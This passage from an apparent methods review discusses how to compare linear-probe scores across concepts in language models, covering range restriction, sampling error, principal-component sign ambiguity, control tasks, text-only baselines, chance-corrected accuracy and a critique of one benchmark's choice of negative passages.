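A correlation also shrinks when the items are too much alike. Suppose that projections and ratings correlate at 0.6 over texts of all kinds, from recipes to court judgments, and that a researcher then keeps only court reports and family quarrels, which halves the standard deviation of the justice ratings. If the relation is linear and the scatter around the line stays the same, the new correlation is

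*r*′ = *ur*/√(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

where *u* is the new standard deviation divided by the old. With *u* = 0.5, the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.35. Choosing extreme texts has the opposite effect, and with *u* = 2 it rises to 0.83. The model is the same in all three cases.

Grand and colleagues removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings in the 31 combinations with significant results. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50, and the agreement between one rater and the rest fell from 0.80 to 0.66. Reliability drops because the real differences shrink while the noise stays about the same. A reliability measured on a wide range of texts is too high for a narrow range, so a researcher has to estimate it on the texts that produced the correlation.

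Even two sets of human ratings of the same property can fail to correlate. *Concreteness/abstractness ratings for two-character Chinese words in MELD-SCH* compares two earlier studies that had 26 words in common, most of them near the middle of both concreteness scales. The ratings of these words correlated at 0.04. If one set had been projections from a language model, a researcher might have concluded that the model did not represent concreteness.

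### Sampling error

Twenty-six words is also a very small sample. If the true correlation is zero, 95% of samples of 20 items give correlations between about −0.44 and 0.44. With 200 items, the range narrows to about ±0.14. Grand and colleagues had at most 50 items per category, so they shuffled the items 10,000 times to see what chance would produce. Only 31 of their 52 combinations were significant on both measures.

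Comparing two correlations takes more data than showing that one of them differs from zero. The standard method transforms each *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). For correlations of 0.6 and 0.4, the *z* values are 0.69 and 0.42. With 50 separate texts for each concept, the standard error of the difference is 0.21, so the gap is well within chance. An 80% probability of detecting it takes about 220 texts per concept. (If people rated the same texts for both concepts, the errors are related, and the researcher should resample whole texts instead.)

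Existing ratings often cover many more words for some concepts than for others. *Machine individuality* (2026) compared language models' ratings of words with published human ratings, and could use 37,056 words for concreteness but only 751 for morality. The chance limits for a correlation are about ±0.01 for concreteness and ±0.07 for morality. Large correlations exceed both limits, but a correlation of 0.05 would be clearly above chance for concreteness and not for morality.

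### The sign of a principal component

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary because the method maximizes the average squared projection, which is the same for a vector *u* and its opposite −*u*. *Directional Nonlinear Principal Components* (2026) describes the result as a line, not a direction. Software therefore has to choose the sign by convention. According to *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026), Stata makes the sum of the vector's entries positive, Matlab makes the largest entry positive and R makes the first entry non-negative. None of these rules depends on the concept, so a correlation of −0.6 may be the same result as 0.6.

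Arbitrary signs distort the results when researchers average over layers, prompts or random samples. If ten runs all have a correlation of 0.6 in size but three vectors point the wrong way, the average is 0.24. Averaging the vectors themselves causes a similar problem. The part that the ten vectors share shrinks to 40% of its length, while the unrelated parts cancel no more than they would if the signs agreed, so noise makes up a larger share of the averaged vector. *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p>1 million* (2014) warns that arbitrary flips can make a stable, non-zero entry of a component look indistinguishable from zero. To correct this, it takes the dot product of each new component with the original one and reverses the new component if the result is negative.

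Some researchers use absolute values instead, as *CORAL* (2026) does when it matches components to the original variables. This is reasonable for matching, but it biases an average score upwards. When the true correlation is zero, the absolute value averages about 0.18 with 20 texts and 0.06 with 200, so a concept can get a higher score just because it has fewer texts.

Choosing the sign with labels avoids this bias if the labels come only from training texts, but the choice is still wrong more often for weak signals. With 20 training texts, the sign is wrong about one time in three if the true correlation is 0.1, but only about one time in 500 if it is 0.6. Over many repetitions, these errors reduce the weaker concept's average score from 0.1 to about 0.03.

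### Scores based on agreement between directions

The abstraction score, which neuroscientists call parallelism, requires no ratings. It is the average cosine between the difference vectors of a concept's minimal pairs, where 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles. If the concept has one direction, these vectors should be roughly parallel. Abstraction here means independence from context, so a tangible concept can score high.

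Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measured this score for 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, in the language model Gemma 4 E2B. Each concept had 80 word pairs, such as "water" and "agua". The average score rose from 0.207 to 0.242, with an increase for every concept, when they made the activation function in the model's last block linear, following their theory. The accuracy of probes trained on 40 of the pairs and tested on the other 40 rose from 0.944 to 0.953. Each test had 80 words, so this gain is less than one more correct word per concept on average. Accuracy fell only for French to Spanish, by one word.

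An average cosine of 0.2 between difference vectors is compatible with an accuracy of 94%. Each difference vector is the sum of a part shared across pairs and a part specific to its pair. If the specific parts are unrelated, the average cosine is roughly the shared part's fraction of the squared length, here about a fifth. Averaging 40 pairs cancels most of the specific parts, so the resulting vector has a cosine of about 0.96 with the shared direction. This is the Spearman–Brown formula again, with word pairs in place of raters.

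The same score can also go with very different accuracies. Yang and colleagues consider a probe that learns a concept in one context and is tested in another, and show that its error rate is approximately

Φ(−α*L*/(2σ))

In this formula, α is the cosine between the concept's directions in the two contexts (not the signal purity), *L* is the distance between the class means in the new context, and σ is the spread along the probe's direction. With α = 0.2, the accuracy is about 95% if *L*/(2σ) is 8 but 79% if it is 4, so an abstraction score cannot replace a measure of separation.

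Studies also define agreement differently. Grand and colleagues compared each difference vector with the average of the others for the same feature and got a mean cosine of 0.53, against 0.10 for other features. An average is less noisy than a single vector, so this method gives higher values than comparing single vectors with each other. Yang and colleagues' 0.207 would become about 0.44 under this method. Grand and colleagues also paired three words at each end of a scale to make nine vectors. Each vector shares a word with four others, which raises the agreement further.

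A cosine also needs a baseline. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) supplied one for 46 image models and ten concepts in *Do vision models know that three is three?* To study the step from two to three, they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each type of image, they matched each image of two with a similar image of three and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then measured how well this direction aligned with the differences in the same type of image or in another type. For the baseline, they replaced the matched pairs with random pairs of images.

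The direction for two to three beat the random pairs in every case within one type of image, but in only 46.9% of cases across types, where dog to horse did so in 99.3%. These percentages count significant tests, so they depend on sample size, which was about 151 images per type and class for dogs and horses but 100 for numbers. That difference is unlikely to explain the gap, because foggy to sunny reached 85.5% with only 30. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a common direction emerges less easily when the images differ in subject. A photo and a sketch of a dog share a shape, while a handwritten "3" and three raised fingers share almost nothing visible. The result is therefore at least as much about how varied a concept's images are as about how abstract the concept is.

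### Correcting two correlations before comparing them

Before any correction, both vectors have to come from the same procedure. Kozlowski and colleagues' average correlation fell by about 20% when they only rescaled the vectors to vary equally in all directions. In Grand and colleagues' tests, using the "more" end of a scale without subtracting its opposite lowered the median correlation from 0.47 to 0.18. This could matter for "dog", which has no opposite to subtract.

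In a hypothetical example, the raw correlations are 0.60 for "dog" and 0.35 for "justice", each from 100 separate texts. To correct them, the researcher has to split both the ratings and the examples behind each reading vector in half, which requires every individual rating, not just the averages. The example also assumes that, once the noise is removed, the justice ratings spread 0.8 times as widely as the dog ratings.

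| | Dog | Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Reliability of ratings | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Reliability of projections | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Corrected for noise | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Also adjusted to equal spread | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The last step is the most debatable, because a point on a justice scale need not equal a point on a dog scale. Choosing texts with a similar spread of ratings avoids the formula but still assumes that the points are equal. The noise correction is less debatable, and it alone changes the conclusion here. With 100 texts per concept, the raw gap of 0.25 is statistically significant, but the corrected gap of 0.13 is not, because dividing by the reliabilities also widens the margins of error. Even if the reliabilities are known exactly, the 95% intervals are 0.24 to 0.74 for "justice" and 0.48 to 0.75 for "dog".

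## Control experiments: random labels and text-only baselines

A probe can also score high by memorizing its training labels, or because the wording of a text reveals the label. Correcting for noise removes neither effect. Researchers measure memorization by training the same probe on random labels, and the contribution of the wording by training a classifier on the text alone.

### Random labels for each word

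Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to test probes for parts of speech. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers, and trained their probes on 39,832 sentences in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave each word type (distinct word) a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. If "dog" was given the tag for a past-tense verb, it had that tag in every training and test sentence. They drew common tags more often than rare ones, so that the mix of tags resembled the real one.

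Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task. The probe has to recognize each word from its activation and remember the tag, so its accuracy on the control task measures how well it can memorize. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and Liang report these percentages:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
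| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the network is much better at memorizing random ones. The network's 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could have achieved much of that accuracy by learning which tag usually goes with which word. The network also made different errors, such as often tagging "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, where the corpus has a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined the plural ending with the fact that the word is part of a name, which a linear probe is less able to do.

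Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common remedy that switches off random units during training, reduced selectivity to 4.1. Linear probes also memorize, since their 71.2% accuracy on random labels is far above chance.

### Two layers in opposite orders

Hewitt and Liang also compared linear probes on ELMo's two layers and on a network with random weights that takes the same word vectors as input. The middle column can be calculated from the other two.

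| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes are 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Earlier studies concluded from accuracy that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest instead that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it as a shortcut.

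The second layer's whole advantage in selectivity comes from its accuracy on the control task, which is 6 points lower, so the advantage doesn't prove that the layer represents parts of speech better. The comparison with the untrained network is more informative. The second layer beats it by only 0.3 points on real tags, but probes on the second layer can rely less on word identity, so they probably use something the network learned.

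### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang argue that only the probe can learn a control task, because no language model has ever seen the random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, dispute this. They replaced the separate classifier with a prefix, a series of trained vectors placed before the text, which prompts GPT-2 itself to output the label. They then compared this method with two ordinary probes, on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

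| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Network probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting appears to learn the most on its own when judged by selectivity, but the least when judged by accuracy on the copy with random weights. On that copy, prompting barely beats always guessing the most frequent tag (12.6%), while both probes do far better. If the control task measured only the method's own capacity, accuracy on random tags should be about the same on both networks. For prompting, it falls from 74.5% on the trained network to 7.7% on the copy, so memorizing the tags must depend on something in the trained network.

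The objection is weaker for linear probes, since logistic regression keeps 35.8 of its 48.8 points when the weights are random. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers also relies on control accuracy varying with the representation. Their results are compatible with Li and colleagues' if control accuracy measures how easily a particular probe can identify words from a particular set of activations. In that case, researchers can't measure it once for a probe and subtract the same value everywhere.

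Pimentel and co-workers proposed control functions as an alternative, which Belinkov describes in information-theoretic terms. A control function *c* changes the activation *h*, for example by discarding everything except the identity of the word. The researcher then compares how much information the original and the changed activations carry about the label *z*:

gain = *I*(*z*; *h*) − *I*(*z*; *c*(*h*))

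Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Pimentel and co-workers considered this a better criterion than selectivity. According to Belinkov, Zhu and Rudzicz later showed that the two are almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments. (Another alternative, description length, combines a probe's performance with its complexity.)

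Information gain doesn't put concepts on one scale either, because its maximum depends on how often the label is positive. A probe can gain at most 1 bit on a label that is positive for half the texts, but only 0.47 bits on one that is positive for one text in ten, even if the model represents both concepts perfectly.

### Comparing selectivity between concepts

Selectivity has the same problem, as Hewitt and Liang's second task shows. The task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the noun an adjective describes. For the control version, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. On ELMo's first layer, a bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6.

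The selectivity for parts of speech was 26.0, which is 19.4 points higher. Only 8.2 of these points come from the real tasks (97.2% against 89.0%). The other 11.2 come from the controls, perhaps because one of three rules is easier to remember than one of 45 tags. Training settings also affect selectivity. With dropout, the bilinear probe's accuracy rose by 1.4 points to 90.4%, but its selectivity rose by 10.1 points to 16.7. Using selectivity to compare how well ELMo represents the two properties would therefore give a gap of 19.4 points without dropout and 13.1 with it.

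Repeated words have a similar effect. A probe can't remember a random label for a word that it never saw in training, so Hewitt and Liang note that control accuracy has a ceiling. If a share *r* of the test words also occur in the training set and there are *k* equally common labels, the ceiling is

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*

Suppose probes for two binary concepts both reach an accuracy of 0.95. In the first concept's test set, 90% of the words also occur in training, but in the second's only 40% do. The control ceilings are 0.95 and 0.70, because a probe can memorize the random labels of words seen in training but can only guess the rest. If both probes reach these ceilings, their selectivities are 0 and 0.25, even though their accuracies on the real labels are equal. A concrete concept whose examples repeat a few words could therefore get a lower selectivity than an abstract one with a more varied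 vocabulary.

The maximum selectivity also depends on the number of labels. With two equally common labels, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a perfect probe that memorizes nothing has a selectivity of 50 points. With five, the maximum is 80. Hewitt and Liang found that training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for parts of speech, because memorizing random tags takes more examples than learning the real pattern. If a researcher has 400 examples of one concept and 4,000 of another, the smaller set may produce the higher selectivity.

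Subtracting control accuracy is safest when the results being compared have nearly the same control task, as when a researcher compares two probes on one set of labels. When comparing two concepts, researchers should report the control scores next to the real ones, since a difference in selectivity can come from either score.

### Controls for labels on whole passages

A label such as "this passage concerns justice" applies to a whole passage, and each passage normally occurs only once. If every passage gets its own random label, the training labels can't help a probe predict the test labels, so the control score will be close to chance even if the probe has memorized its entire training set. Belinkov also notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of sentences.

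In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained small networks to predict from two countries' vectors whether the countries share a border. When they shuffled the answers as a control, accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six language models. Selectivity, which is accuracy minus control accuracy, ranged from 0.30 to 0.37 and was therefore about the same as accuracy minus 0.5.

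A useful control for passages needs random labels with a pattern the probe could exploit. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built two such controls for reasoning. They let a language model solve a problem step by step and saved the activation of every token it wrote. Then they asked the model for an immediate answer, replaced one activation in that run with a saved one, and checked whether the answer was now correct. They used a linear probe to predict from the saved activation whether the replacement would make the answer correct, which is an abstract label not tied to any particular word.

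Replacements succeeded more often with activations from early in the solution. A probe could therefore do well by working out a token's position and predicting the success rate there. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe:

- For the origin control, they gave each position in the solution one random label, which applied to every problem. The probe can solve this task only by recognizing positions.
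- For the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. Every position keeps its true success rate, but the probe can no longer learn which problems succeed there.

They calculated selectivity from AUROC instead of accuracy. Over 25 tasks with LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 for the origin control and 0.552 for the within-position control. Position alone therefore explains little of the average score, but the tasks differed:

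| | Multistep arithmetic | Logical deduction with five objects |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.879 | 0.814 |
| Selectivity, origin control | 0.132 | 0.246 |
| Selectivity, within-position control | 0.180 | 0.291 |

Arithmetic has a higher AUROC than logical deduction but lower selectivity on both controls. The within-position result is easier to interpret. The control probe's AUROC was 0.699 for arithmetic, so position predicts success well there, but only 0.523 for logical deduction. The real arithmetic probe may still have used much more than position, because the contributions of overlapping sources of information don't add up to the total AUROC. Comparing only pairs of activations from the same position would test this more directly.

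Origin-control scores partly reflect solution length. The eight tasks with the highest scores all had solutions that averaged fewer than 150 tokens. Shorter solutions probably raise the score because they have fewer positions to memorize. The subtraction again removes a different amount for each task.

A probe for "justice" might rely on the source of a passage. If the passages come from tagged newspaper articles, a researcher could test for this by giving each article a random label, training the probe on some of its passages and testing it on the others. A high control score would mean that the probe can recognize articles, for instance from recurring names. Keeping all passages from an article in either the training set or the test set prevents this shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas did the equivalent by never splitting one problem between training and test. Patterns that articles share,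 such as the style of a court reporter, would need a separate control.

### Text-only baselines

Random labels show how much a probe can memorize, but not whether the real labels are easy to predict from the wording. A text-only baseline measures this directly. Comparing a probe with the baseline can show whether the network has made the label easier to extract than it was from simple features of the text. The activations can't contain extra information about the label, because the network computes them from the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that no probe on the activations can therefore outperform the best possible classifier on the text itself.

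Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used three baselines of increasing sophistication. They studied requests that people make to AI agents, and trained linear probes for three yes-or-no properties of each request:

- Source: whether the agent needs information from outside, such as a current price.
- Transformation: whether it has to process information, for example by calculating or comparing.
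- World Effect: whether it has to change something, for example by making a booking.

Three text-only baselines were trained on the same 1,600 requests as the probes. The first, a bag of words, used the frequencies of words and word pairs. The second, an n-gram classifier, also used short strings of characters. The third used sentence embeddings from E5, a separate neural network that turns a text into one vector. On 920 ordinary test requests, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three properties right 94.0% of the time. The bag of words did so 83.3% of the time, the n-gram classifier 86.0% and the E5 baseline 84.1%, while guessing would give 12.5%. Most of the probes' accuracy could therefore be achieved without Llama.

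Choo and colleagues then wrote a deceptive test set of 220 requests whose wording suggests a wrong answer. One request quotes a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests looking up live data, but the answer is in the request. The probes' accuracy fell by more than 30 points to 60.5%, and the best baseline's fell to 38.6%. The probes' lead grew from 8 points to 22, which is good evidence that they use more than surface cues. Their drop in accuracy suggests that they use those cues too, although the deceptive requests may also be harder in other ways.

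In Subhnil and colleagues' experiments, simple baselines did nearly as well as probes or better. They trained small transformers, which are more flexible than linear probes, on the activations of two Qwen3 models solving hard mathematics problems. The models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the probes predicted whether the final answer was correct. The probes' AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A text baseline with eleven features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probes therefore fell short of the 0.05 lead that Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to require.

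The result depends on which classifier the text baseline uses. This one used gradient-boosted trees, which can combine features nonlinearly. A logistic regression on the same eleven features reached only 0.755 and 0.738, and against it the probes would have passed the 0.05 threshold for both models. A baseline gives only a lower bound on how well the label can be predicted from text alone, so a probe's lead may shrink against a better baseline.

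They also tried to locate the step at which a solution went wrong, defined as the point after which the model's continuations rarely reached the right answer. The baseline was a length rule that places this step at a fixed fraction of the way through every solution. For the smaller model, the length rule came within two steps of the correct location 46.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a probe trained for the task. The probe beat the rule in none of ten runs. For the larger model, the rule scored 50.3% and another kind of probe scored at most 42.9%.

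Without the length rule as a baseline, 46% might have looked like a real ability to find errors. But the activations probably carry some information beyond length, because the averaged predictions of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two training variants. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels hide the rest of that information.

Researchers can try to remove the influence of text properties that are hard to balance in advance. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, built probes for 25 language models from the difference of class means between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They trained each probe on one grammatical rule, such as subject-verb agreement, and tested it on others. A probe might transfer between rules just because the example sentences look alike, so they measured how similar each pair of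 sentence sets was in length, vocabulary and the model's activations.

All three kinds of similarity correlated with the probes' accuracy. After a regression removed their contribution, the accuracies stayed well above those of probes trained on shuffled labels. These adjusted accuracies are probably cautious estimates, because similar activations may themselves result from how the model represents grammar.

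Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable, so Li and Kim trained additional probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the original probes had been detecting probability, scores should have fallen sharply, but the largest average drop for any model was 3.2 points. Changing the training set is more convincing than a regression because it doesn't assume a particular relation between the nuisance factor and the score.

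Li and Kim also measured how large an effect could arise by chance. They ran probes on the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there is nothing to detect, and the scores differed from those of shuffled-label probes by −2.6 to 1.7 points. They then counted a probe as successful only if it beat the shuffled-label probes by at least 5 points and the difference was statistically significant.

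### Keywords and concrete concepts

Texts about a concrete concept often name it, and this alone can produce a large gap in scores. Take a rule that only checks whether a text contains a keyword. If a share *k* of the positive texts contain it and a share *f* of the negative texts do, then

AUROC = (1 + *k* − *f*)/2

Suppose 95% of the texts about dogs contain the word "dog" and 1% of the others do. A classifier that only checks for the word then has an AUROC of 0.97. If "justice" appears in 20% of the texts about justice and 4% of the others, the same method has an AUROC of 0.58. These are the scores of the two invented probes from the beginning. The gap between them could therefore come from how often people use a word when they write about a topic, without any language model.

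The evidence that real concrete concepts owe more of their scores to keywords is indirect. Choo and colleagues give separate results for the deceptive requests aimed at each property:

| Property | Best text baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 64.9% | 72.7% |
| Transformation | 55.7% | 67.1% |
| World Effect | 79.5% | 97.3% |

World Effect depends most directly on wording, because its labels follow the verbs in the request. "Find a hotel" is labeled as changing nothing, even if the person obviously means to book one. The text-only baseline does best on this property, although the requests were written to mislead it, as one would expect if explicit wording makes a concept easier to classify. But the probe's lead over the baseline is also largest here, at 17.8 points compared with 7.8 and 11.4 for the other two properties. Clear verbal markers may also make a property easier for a language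 model to represent, so a high text-only score doesn't show that the probe relied only on wording.

The table supports a link between explicit wording and high scores, though each result rests on only 70 to 77 requests. It does not directly test the effect of concreteness, because all three properties are abstract, meaning remote from sensory experience. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* showed with a word-only classifier that abstract concepts can have verbal markers too.

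To test whether keywords explain the gap between two concepts' probe scores, a researcher can train a bag-of-words classifier for each concept and rescore the probes on texts without the obvious keywords. If the "dog" probe falls from 0.97 to 0.70 on texts that never name a dog or a breed, most of its lead came from those words. Removing keywords only from the test set shows how much the existing probe relies on them, and removing them from the training set as well shows whether a probe could have learned the concept without them.

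### Chance-corrected accuracy and error reduction

Two formulas go some way towards a common scale. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, needed one because their probes had different numbers of classes. Some probes had to decide whether a pedestrian was present in a simulated street scene, and others had to count from zero to four pedestrians. Guessing gives 50% in the first case and 20% in the second. They used chance-corrected accuracy,

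*a*′ = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

where *a* is the accuracy and *c* is the chance level, and they set the result to 0 if *a* was below *c*. It is the share of the distance from guessing to perfection that the probe covers. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 for two classes and 0.50 for five.

The same correction works for AUROC, where the chance level *c* is always 0.5 and the formula becomes 2 × AUROC − 1. The invented scores of 0.97 and 0.58 become 0.94 and 0.16. Since *c* is the same for both concepts, the correction can't change their order.

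Liétard and colleagues used proportional error reduction for probes that predict quantities, such as the population of a country:

reduction = 1 − (error on the real task)/(error on the control task)

A value of 0 means that the probe does no better than on the control, and 1 means that it makes no errors. For classification, if the control accuracy is at chance, the control error is 1 − *c* and the formula gives the chance-corrected accuracy. If a text-only baseline replaces the control task, the formula gives the share of the baseline's errors that the probe avoids.

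A poor control makes a probe's error reduction look better. When Liétard and colleagues used a linear probe to predict countries' populations, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of six models (0.37), even though its actual error was the largest. Its error on the shuffled data was also unusually high. A weak text-only baseline would inflate the result in the same way.

The choice of formula can also reverse a comparison. In Choo and colleagues' results, the probes beat the best baseline by 8 points on ordinary requests and 22 on deceptive ones. But they made 57% fewer errors than the baseline on ordinary requests and only 36% fewer on deceptive ones, where the baseline made many more errors. Both comparisons are correct, so a report should give the probe and baseline accuracies as well as the summary score.

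In a hypothetical example, a researcher labels passages as about dogs or not, and grades other passages on five levels from "unrelated to justice" to "mainly about justice". All classes are equally common.

| | Dog | Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 2 | 5 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chance accuracy | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy minus chance | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 |
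| Text-only accuracy | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Error reduction relative to the text-only baseline | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Subtracting chance gives "dog" and "justice" equal scores, but "dog" scores higher on chance-corrected accuracy and "justice" scores slightly higher on error reduction. Chance-corrected accuracy measures how much of the task the probe solves by any means. Error reduction measures how much the activations help with the part of the task that simple text features leave unsolved, which is closer to what people want to know about the model.

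Both formulas assume that an accuracy of 1 is possible. If people agree on the five-level grade only 80% of the time, a realistic maximum for "justice" might be 0.80, while for "dog" it might be 0.98. Using these maxima in place of 1, as Garg did with a floor and a ceiling, changes the chance-corrected values to 0.83 and 0.67 and the error reductions to 0.33 and 0.55. The maximum can't be calculated from either formula, because it depends on how reliable the labels are and how many passages contain any evidence of the concept.

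The formulas also don't remove sampling error, and dividing by a small number magnifies it. If the probe and the baseline make unrelated errors on 200 test passages per concept, the 95% interval for the error reduction is about −0.22 to 0.58 for "dog" and 0.24 to 0.49 for "justice". The intervals will usually be narrower because the two classifiers tend to fail on the same passages, and resampling whole passages accounts for this. Even so, the baseline for "dog" makes only 28 errors, so a few passages can change the result considerably.

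Neither formula adjusts for the number of training examples or for how the researcher chose the negative passages. If the negative passages were stories about cats instead of recipes, the "dog" probe and its text-only baseline would probably both be less accurate, and the error reduction could rise or fall.

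## Surveys that score many concepts under one protocol

A survey can give every concept the same model, layer, probe and number of examples, but each concept still needs its own positive and negative passages. The choice of negatives alone can make a concept look easy or hard, so differences between the scores may not come from the concepts themselves. *PoolBench* shows how large this problem can be, because its source tables list where the passages for all 17 concepts came from.

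### Scores from 0.39 to 0.96

Ayushi Agarwal, who built the benchmark, scored each concept on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B using five-fold cross-validation. Most passages have 300 to 500 tokens. On average over the three models and 19 pooling rules, planning reached an AUROC of 0.959, depression 0.954, code documentation 0.948 and bureaucratic prose 0.945. Legal formality (0.412), contrast (0.408), hedging (0.405) and causation (0.389) scored lowest. The choice of layer hardly affects this order, as scores for the same concepts and pooling rules had rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between layers.

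None of the 17 concepts is tangible like a dog, so the benchmark can't be used to compare concrete concepts with abstract ones. But intangible concepts can score very high, since planning, one of three concepts Agarwal labels "semantic-abstract", has the highest score of the 17.

Agarwal describes the lowest five concepts, which also include negation density, as limited by the representation, meaning that the layer does not encode them in a form that better pooling could recover. In the paper's two main checks, a nonlinear probe scored no better than the linear one, and a reference method that uses the model's gradients to give important tokens more weight also scored poorly. Both checks use the same passages and labels as the original probes, so they can't detect a problem with the passages. The first result also conflicts with the paper's own list of concepts on which the nonlinear probe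 did clearly better on Llama and Gemma, which includes legal formality and negation density.

The low scores are below chance, though the paper describes them as near chance. With 700 passages per class, scores at chance would have a standard deviation of about 0.015, or 0.022 with Hai and Li's correction for cross-validation. Even with the larger figure, an AUROC of 0.41 is about four standard deviations below 0.5. On Llama, causation scored below 0.5 under all 19 pooling rules. The paper attributes the nonlinear probe's even lower scores to overfitting, but a probe that overfits meaningless labels should still average 0.5. Cross-validation can push scores below chance if it puts two versions of the same passage in different folds, and the paper does not say whether its folds kept them together.

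The models very likely encode these properties at some tokens, even if the probes on pooled activations failed to use them. For the low-scoring concepts, the negative passages are copies of the positive ones without the words that mark the concept, such as "because" for causation. A text-only baseline that looks for those words should separate the passages almost perfectly, and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed that word identity is easy to read from individual activations.

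### Rewritten and separately collected negatives

The source tables suggest another explanation for the gap. The scores below are for Llama with mean pooling, which averages the activations of all tokens. The top scores are higher here than in the overall averages, which include several poor pooling rules.

| Concept | AUROC | Positive passages | Negative passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1.00 | wikiHow, Reddit, Yelp | Same three sites, without planning keywords |
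| Depression | 1.00 | Reddit posts about depression | Mental-health posts without depression markers |
| Bureaucratic prose | 1.00 | US legislation | Yelp reviews |
| Narrative | 1.00 | Short stories | Wikipedia |
| Academic tone | 1.00 | Scientific abstracts | Reddit posts |
| Code documentation | 1.00 | Python documentation | Reddit posts |
| Numerical precision | 0.98 | Scientific abstracts | News without digits |
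| Toxicity | 0.90 | Toxic comments | Other comments from the same sources |
| Deference | 0.89 | Polite messages | Neutral and impolite messages |
| Film-review sentiment | 0.88 | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
| Frustration | 0.87 | Yelp, Reddit, news | Same passages, rewritten |
| Contrast | 0.43 | Abstracts, news, legislation | Same passages, rewritten |
| Negation density | 0.43 | Scientific abstracts | Same passages, rewritten |
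| Legal formality | 0.42 | Court opinions, EU and US legislation | Same passages, rewritten |
| Hedging | 0.42 | Abstracts, news, legislation | Same passages, rewritten |
| Conditionality | 0.42 | Abstracts, news, legislation | Same passages, rewritten |
| Causation | 0.41 | Abstracts, news, legislation | Same passages, rewritten |

The ten concepts with separately collected negatives average 0.96, and all score 0.88 or more. The seven with rewritten negatives average 0.49, and six of them score between 0.41 and 0.43.

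The most telling comparison is between bureaucratic prose and legal formality, two closely related concepts whose positive passages come partly from the same collection of US bills. The negatives for bureaucratic prose are Yelp reviews, so a probe can succeed by detecting almost any difference between a bill and a restaurant review. The negatives for legal formality are the same legal texts with the legal markers removed or paraphrased. Bureaucratic prose scores 1.00 and legal formality scores 0.42, but Llama seems very unlikely to represent the first perfectly and the second not at all.

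Agarwal chose the method according to the type of concept. Concepts that depend on particular words or connectives usually got rewritten negatives, while concepts spread over a whole passage got separate ones. This is a reasonable way to build each stimulus set, but it confounds concept type with stimulus design. The 0.48 gap between the two averages could come from the concepts, the negatives or both, and the scores can't show how much each contributes.

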